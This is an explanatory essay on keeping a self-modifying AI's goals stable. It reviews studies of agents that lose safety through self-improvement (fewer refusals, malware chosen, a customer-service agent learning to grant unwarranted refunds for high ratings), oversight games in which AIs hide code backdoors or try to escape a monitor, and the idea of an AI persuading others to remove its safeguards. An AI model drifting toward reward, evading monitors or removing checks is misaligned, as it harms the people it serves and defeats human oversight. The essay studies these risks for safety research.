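| System and measure | Before | After self-improvement | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
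| Coding agent with memory: harmful attempts that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Group of agents: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Group of agents: harmful attempts that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In both systems, the instruction restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. But it was a single correction, so these results do not measure how well repeated feedback on safety would work.

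The new procedure for the group of agents looked harmless. Three agents attempted each task independently, and a further step selected the best answer. That step tended to pick the more detailed answer, so it chose a complete piece of malicious software over a harmless simulation. The procedure had evolved to produce better code, and its feedback did not distinguish better answers to legitimate requests from better answers to harmful ones.

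Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps on problems the models had set for themselves, and tested their safety every 10 steps. Safety fell steadily, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one such model, additional safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the original level.

In another experiment, the decline was sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. The ratings measured whether the customer was pleased, but the agent was also supposed to protect the company's interests. The researchers tested only ten requests at each stage, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

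*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar danger, in which AI models that began aligned moved towards unaligned behaviour as they adapted to their experience. An agent could learn to break a rule because doing so repeatedly brought it a high reward, and agents in a group could imitate others that had already started. Alignment training based on reinforcement learning offered only limited protection. The feedback here rewarded the deviation, so the result is what the feedback model predicts when feedback pulls towards the wrong point.

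*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It gave personal-assistant agents access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and other records. The agents could update their instructions, their handling of memory, or their tools, but not the underlying language model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also keeps the language model fixed, so any change in safety has to come from accumulated experience.

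Das and colleagues built 48 sequences of tasks. In each one, the agent first worked on ordinary requests and changed itself in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped it from changing itself further and gave it new tasks. It could complete these safely, but an agent that had learned to give complete answers might, for example, send someone access details they didn't need. The researchers gave the same new tasks to an otherwise identical agent that had never changed itself.

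The agents that had changed themselves completed more tasks than the unchanged agents in every comparison but one. They also made safety mistakes in every comparison, while the unchanged agents remained safe. The study included Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem also affects newer models than those in the 2025 experiments.

These results don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The researchers selected tests that the unchanged agents passed, then revised the tasks up to five times, looking for failures in the changed ones. This is a sensible way to find out whether the problem exists, but it makes the difference between the two groups look larger than it would be on randomly chosen tasks. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own, though the researchers checked the accuracy of its judgements.

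More important for the argument, the agents learned whether they had completed each task but never saw their safety scores. The experiment therefore shows that feedback on usefulness alone does not keep agents safe, but it is not evidence against feedback that also measures safety. Das and colleagues found that a monitor reading the agents' written reasoning could prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, which suggests that a second kind of feedback can help.

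### Chains of overseers

Feedback that measures safety still requires an overseer who can recognise unsafe work. If people can't judge a very capable AI directly, they could use a trusted, weaker AI to supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise the next. Iterated amplification is one way to build such a chain. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such chains would succeed.

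Language models played four games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to prevent it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposing debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it.

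The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins on average about ten games in eleven. They gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game, then measured how these ratings changed with general ability. They used the fitted trends to calculate how many links would give a chain its best chance of success. The table shows the results for a final AI 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

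| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds | Best number of links as the gap in ability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | rises |
| Debate | 51.7% | rises |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | two over a middle range, then one |
| Wargames | 9.4% | rises |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the chance of success generally falls further as the gap grows.

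A chain can help because each overseer faces a smaller gap, but each added link is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues multiply the success chances of the links together, just as the compounding-failure argument multiplies the chances of surviving each rewrite. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and the final AI is 800 points above the first overseer. If ability in the game rises point for point with general ability, their formula gives the following results.

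| Number of links | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | 91% | 0.005% |

Four links work best here. Adding links makes each step easier, but the overseer still fails about one step in eleven even when the two sides have equal general ability. For games that strongly favour the overseer, the researchers show that the best number of links approaches the total gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about one link for every 174 points. A 400-point gap needs two or three links, and a 2,000-point gap needs 11 or 12. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, one link is best.

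The most useful way to improve a long chain is therefore to give the overseer a larger advantage at every link. Under the Elo formula, each additional 400 points divides the odds of failure by ten. A 99 percent chance of getting through ten links requires an advantage of about 1,200 points at each link, and the same chance over a billion links requires about 4,400. The second figure is unreliable because the researchers fitted their ratings to ordinary wins and losses, not to events that happen once in 100 billion games.

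In two of the games, Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but only slightly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped opponents more, but mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. The working backdoors written by more capable models were no harder to detect than those written by less capable ones. These results suggest that designers may be able to find forms of oversight that favour the overseer as both sides improve.

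The success rates are weak evidence about real oversight. The models were only following instructions to deceive, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The researchers measured single links and calculated how a chain would perform, so they did not observe errors passing from one link to the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between links could make the errors larger or smaller. The formula also leaves out later repair.

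They also consider a whole chain of oversight that must succeed repeatedly, with permanent loss of control after the first failure. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of keeping control through N attempts is (1 − p)^N, the same formula used in the compounding-failure argument. With a 10 percent chance of failure per attempt, the chance of still having control drops below half after seven attempts. The researchers suggest that policy and system design might make such attempts less frequent, which would slow the loss of control even if nobody could make each attempt safer.

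## Whether proof itself escapes the problem

Testing, ordinary judgement and chains of overseers all carry some chance of failure each time an AI relies on them. Proof is supposed to avoid this because the conclusion of a correct proof is true whenever the axioms are true. An AI that approves a billion rewrites from the same axioms therefore takes the risk of a false axiom only once.

### A risk taken once

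Let a be the chance that the axioms or the specification are wrong. Let e be the chance that a rewrite corrupts the goals in a way the proof doesn't cover, such as a hardware fault. The chance of losing the goals over N rewrites is then at most

a + Ne

If a is 5 percent and e is 10^−15, a billion rewrites add only a one-in-a-million chance of failure, so the total stays at about 5 percent. If each rewrite instead relied on a fresh judgement with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the goals would have about a 49 percent chance of surviving 14 rewrites.

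The makers can also put all their effort into reducing a. Many experts could spend years checking one set of axioms, which nobody could do for a billion separate judgements. The effort matters because if two axioms contradict each other, every statement has a proof, and the AI could approve any rewrite.

Whether the risk comes only once depends on which assumption is in doubt. The axioms of arithmetic stay true however the AI changes, but a specification describes the parts of a particular design. Suppose the specification requires the planner to always choose the action with the highest value in a certain table. If a later version has no planner and no table, someone has to write a new specification and may get it wrong.

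If each new specification has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the goals have a 60 percent chance of surviving ten of them and a 0.6 percent chance of surviving 100. The risk then compounds with each new specification rather than with each rewrite. This is still a large improvement if new specifications are rare. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times but needs only 20 specifications, the risk compounds only 20 times.

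An AI could reduce the risk further by proving that the new specification agrees with the old one wherever both apply. That proof would not cover the cases the old specification left out, which are often the reason for the redesign.

Learning alone might make a specification out of date. One commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* proposed an AI that could change only its beliefs. Its methods of thinking and deciding would be fixed, and its goal would be written into the part that decides. But the commenter noticed that a goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs. A proof that the deciding code is unchanged would not establish that the goal still refers to the same things.

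### From the ideal computer to the real one

Fallenstein expected error correction to bring a real machine close to the ideal computer that a proof describes, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a processor makes an undetected error in one approval out of a million. If three processors do the same work and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two make an error on the same approval, which happens about three times in a trillion. Over a billion rewrites, the risk of a wrong result is about 0.3 percent. With five processors, it falls to about one in 100 million.

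Extra processors protect against cosmic rays because a ray strikes one processor and not its neighbours, but they don't protect against a design fault that every processor shares. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, and three such chips would have agreed on the wrong answer. A proof about the chip's design can rule out such a fault, but only if the description of the ideal machine includes everything that matters. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, extracts secrets by measuring how long a processor takes over certain operations, even though the processor is working as its designers intended. A proof about an ideal machine in which operations take no time can't rule out such an attack, and extra processors don't prevent it either.

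Other assumptions concern the world outside the computer. In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein said that an AI might, for example, prove that its image-processing code always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that the code works correctly under assumptions that experience has shown to hold in a very large number of cases. The first theorem follows from the code alone, but the second is only as reliable as the experience behind its assumptions. If those assumptions can fail afresh in each new situation, the AI still faces the kind of risk that proof was meant to remove.

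A program can be proved correct against the wrong specification. A programmer who wants to sort a list might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so it could be proved correct. The programmer can easily fix this by also requiring that the output contain the same items as the input. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for human values, or a way to tell when such a list is complete.

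### Errors in proofs and in verified software

Mathematicians have published many wrong proofs, though nobody knows the rate. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects examples, describes its evidence as anecdotal. Its highest figure comes from Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews and reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were plain wrong. Another mathematician, asked about a rate of 1 percent, thought that far fewer papers than that had serious flaws.

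Theorems tend to hold even when their published proofs contain errors. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the errors in them. According to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, she could repair every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. But some false claims have also lasted a long time. Marin Mersenne believed in the 17th century that 2^67 − 1 was prime, and nobody published its factors until 1903.

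Proofs of this quality would not be nearly good enough for a self-modifying AI. Suppose half of them contain a flaw, and the theorem is false in one out of every hundred flawed proofs. If an AI relied on them, one in 200 of the rewrites it approved would be bad, and its goals would have a 61 percent chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

The good record of mathematical results may also depend on how mathematicians choose what to prove. They usually have strong reasons to believe a statement before they try to prove it, so even a faulty proof often has a true conclusion. An AI that generates many possible rewrites and adopts whichever ones pass lacks this protection. If a bug lets one harmful rewrite in a million through, and the AI tries a billion harmful candidates, about 1,000 will pass. The risk therefore depends on how many candidates the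 AI tries, which can be far more than the number it adopts.

Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had machine-checked proofs in mind, which avoid most of these errors. The best evidence on such proofs comes from software, and it is fairly encouraging about the parts the proofs cover. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a formal proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. They found wrong translations in every compiler they tested except the version of CompCert then under development, which they had tested for about six years of processor time.

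They did find faults in earlier versions of CompCert, outside what the proof covered. In one case, the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor could not represent. The next program in the chain happened to reject it.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three formally verified systems that run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None of these 16 were in the protocols that the proofs were about. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions about, for example, files and network messages. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

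These studies suggest that the formula's e can be very small for the property a proof covers, but that a is not negligible. People could find each of the sixteen bugs in the three systems once and fix it, which is the kind of risk that is supposed to remain after a proof. That many bugs would be alarming if each one could corrupt an AI's goals.

### The Löbian obstacle

A proof about a finished program is one thing, and a proof about a successor that will itself rely on proofs is another. Suppose an AI uses a formal system T and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. For any action y, it can easily prove

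if the successor does y, then T proves that y is safe.

To approve the successor, it needs to prove

if the successor does y, then y is safe.

The missing step is "if T proves that y is safe, then y is safe", which anyone who trusts T will accept. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S. The AI can therefore obtain this step only by proving in advance that each action is safe, and it can't do this if it doesn't know what a more capable successor will think of doing.

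The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then S". T can prove that if it proves L, it also proves S. If T can also prove "if T proves S, then S", it can combine the two to prove "if T proves L, then S", which is L. T has then proved L, so it also proves S. A system that could prove "if T proves S, then S" about itself for every S would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would approve every rewrite.

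There are several ways around this, but all have drawbacks. A stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable, so an AI could start with a very strong system and pass a slightly weaker one to each successor. But each successor can then prove less than its predecessor, and the process can continue for only a limited number of successors. The 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoids this decline with an endless series of systems, each of which proves the next reliable under a certain condition. However, the first system also proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which is almost certainly false.

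The other method includes an unknown number k in the system and lowers k by one each time the AI trusts a successor. People outside the system can see that k may be as large as they like, but the AI can conclude that a successor is safe only by assuming that k is still above zero. It is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe this.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post, revives an older idea in which a program proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly. The post says this is enough for basic tiling but will probably be brittle. These results show that the obstacle is not an impossibility theorem for self-modification, but they are about agents in simple logical settings, and none is a method an engineer could use.

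### Programs and their descendants

Steinhardt thought an AI might avoid the difficulty by choosing rewrites that are easy to verify. In his 2013 exchange with Fallenstein, he described a program with one routine for choosing actions. Before replacing that routine, the program tries to verify that the new one will always achieve higher utility after some point. No method is likely to determine this for every possible routine, but the program writes the new routine itself, so it can write only routines it can check.

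Steinhardt suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and drawing an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the present group to a disastrous one, no disaster can happen. Some arrows may stand for events that could never occur, so the AI will sometimes reject a safe routine, but it won't accept a dangerous one as long as no arrow is missing. Program verifiers use such methods successfully on fairly complex systems. Steinhardt also suggested requiring a proof of safety for every rewrite, and did not think it a great loss to give up rewrites that are safe but unprovable.

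Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started with this last proposal. She did not object to giving up unprovable rewrites. She was concerned, as with the millionth AI in a chain, that Steinhardt's methods are for reasoning about what one program will do, not about what its distant successors will build. She also thought that Steinhardt was already using the disputed step. He judged his scheme safe because he believed that a rewrite with a safety proof is safe, and the AI would need to be able to conclude the same about its successor.

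Another participant gives the example of an AI controlling a robotic arm that bakes cakes in a box, which also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may also propose changes to its own code, subject to the same veto. If it proposes replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one, the module needs only a proof that both routines return the same output. Current tools can supply that proof, and Löb's theorem poses no obstacle to it.

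Suppose the AI wants to replace the safety module with a more intelligent one that permits some plans the old one would veto. The two modules should disagree about those plans, so the AI cannot prove they behave alike. Instead, the old module has to establish that the new one will be right in cases neither has met. Steinhardt's methods can handle changes of the first kind, but Fallenstein's objection applies to this kind. An AI might become very capable through the first kind alone, leaving its safety module unchanged, and the obstacle would then seldom arise. But a fixed module would eventually have to judge plans it is too simple to understand.

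Cai and colleagues prove that evidence about only the first rewrite of a self-improving agent guarantees nothing about later rewrites if later updates are unrestricted. They construct two cases in which everything about the first rewrite is identical, including the candidates, the tests and the chosen successor. In one case a later rewrite can still improve the agent, and in the other no later rewrite changes anything. The result concerns performance, not goals, but the reasoning supports Fallenstein. A guarantee for the whole chain requires restricting what later versions may do or proving something about how they will choose.

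### Tiling with approximate knowledge

In 2013, Fallenstein doubted that the obstacle would disappear once an AI reasoned with probabilities, because similar self-referential arguments also defeat simple forms of probabilistic reasoning. Stuart Armstrong pointed out, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on his observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They call a set of properties tiling if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them.

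Their agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Under certain assumptions, they prove that such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. It can gain at least as much by letting its later self decide as by forcing its later self to act in some way.

The assumptions are demanding. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not trigger further modifications, which excludes the long chains that the compounding-failure argument is about. The agent must also know the value of its best future action, or overestimate it, without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also assume that the hardware runs the software faithfully, and they give proof sketches rather than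 full proofs.

They expect that some limits on modification will remain even in the most realistic theorems. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself is good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. This is close to Fallenstein's reason for distrusting tests.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up paper, lets the agent be wrong about the value of its future action by up to ε. This error does not grow during the proof, so the agent prefers a modification to its best alternative by at most ε. Two other steps of the proof can also introduce errors, and the total error is the sum of the three.

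The paper then examines whether the agent can learn to make these errors small. It uses a logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the inductor gives each statement a price, as if it were a stock, while a slow process of deduction reveals which statements are theorems. Under further assumptions, the agent's average error over all its decisions tends to zero.

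An average error that tends to zero doesn't limit the number of serious errors. Suppose the agent makes a large error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number. Its average error tends to zero, but by the billionth round it has made more than 31,000 large errors. These are only about 0.003 percent of its decisions, but one might be enough to lose the goals. A guarantee against compounding would have to keep the total of the errors small, as in Sinick's series of falling failure chances.

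The rounds are successive decisions by one agent with one inductor, not successive rewrites. The paper leaves open what happens if a successor has its own inductor, which may assign different probabilities to the same statements. So the errors add up within a single proof and shrink on average as one agent learns, but nobody has shown how they behave across a chain of successors.

Both papers also address a slightly different question from the one Yudkowsky asked in 2006. They show when an agent has no reason to change itself, whereas he worried about an agent that intends to keep its goals but makes a mistake. An agent that doesn't want to change its decision rule could still damage it while trying to make the code run faster.

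Researchers are still working toward more realistic theorems. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of the programme, says that sufficiently realistic tiling theorems should yield principles for building trustworthy systems. It also calls tiling a rather severe requirement for theories of decision-making. In *coherent care*, a later essay from the programme, the author says he has many ideas for the next theorem but finds it difficult to narrow them down to an achievable step.

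### Settling for less than proof

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, gives up on absolute guarantees. He proposes giving an AI "metagoals", or goals about how its other goals may change. One kind keeps the main goals nearly constant, while the other lets them change only at a moderate pace. He doubts that unchangeable code or guardian AIs would constrain an advanced system, because its adaptable parts could find ways around the fixed ones, and the system could bribe or persuade others to remove them.

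The first kind uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that takes the AI's present state to its next one. Suppose F always brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor. By the theorem, applying F repeatedly then leads to a single fixed point, a state that F leaves unchanged. If the factor is a half, two states that start one unit apart are within a thousandth of a unit after ten steps. Goertzel applies a version of the theorem to probabilities over the AI's possible states, and requires only that F bring them together on average. He describes his proofs as rough sketches.

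A contraction would prevent drift, but its fixed point doesn't depend on where the process starts, so good initial goals provide no protection. The AI ends up with the goals its makers intended only if those goals are F's fixed point, and to ensure that, the makers have to specify F correctly. This is the specification problem again, and a mistake in F would act like a constant bias in feedback.

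Limits on the pace of change are easier to satisfy but guarantee less, because small steps in one direction can still move an AI's goals far over a billion rewrites. Goertzel might not regard this as a failure, since he wants an AI to be able to grow into forms that its earlier versions could not have understood. For developers who do consider it a failure, a slow pace mainly gives overseers more time to notice the change.

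An alternative from engineering is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce them. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training continues. A safety case can combine a proof about one component with test results for another and expert judgement about a third, so it doesn't require a formal definition of good goals.

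A safety case relies on judgement, so it is far less certain than a machine-checked proof, and every new system brings a new risk of error. If each case has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of no such mistake is about 90 percent over ten cases and 59 percent over 53. Safety cases therefore suit a future with a few large rewrites that people review one at a time. They could not keep an AI safe through a billion rewrites, and people could not review that many.

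### AI systems that write proofs

In 2013, Muehlhauser doubted Fallenstein's expectation that an AI could prove theorems about all its own parts. He said formal verification scales badly because the computations become intractable and people need many hours to write a correct specification of a complicated system. The record supports him. Researchers verified the seL4 operating-system kernel in 2009, and the proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

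Fallenstein replied that future AIs would be smarter than people and wouldn't tire of turning their mathematical intuitions into long series of dull steps. She also suggested that people find this work hard because the brain and a formal system have very different ways of representing why a program should work. The designers of an artificial mind could give it intuitions that translate easily into proofs. It might even do much of its thinking about code directly in formal proofs.

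AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs, so the first part of her forecast looks much better than it did in 2013. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step. The difficulty of finding a proof is therefore a much weaker objection than it was. But these systems are largely neural networks, not the kind of mind Fallenstein imagined. Their proofs are about mathematics or ordinary software, not about the billions of learned numbers that determine their own behaviour.

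Muehlhauser's point about specifications has weakened less. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof began, and a mistranslation would have led it to prove the wrong theorem. Those problems were already precise before anyone translated them. But to prove that a successor has the same goals, an AI would need a formal statement of what it means for a neural network to have a goal, and nobody has yet written one that people have good reason to trust.
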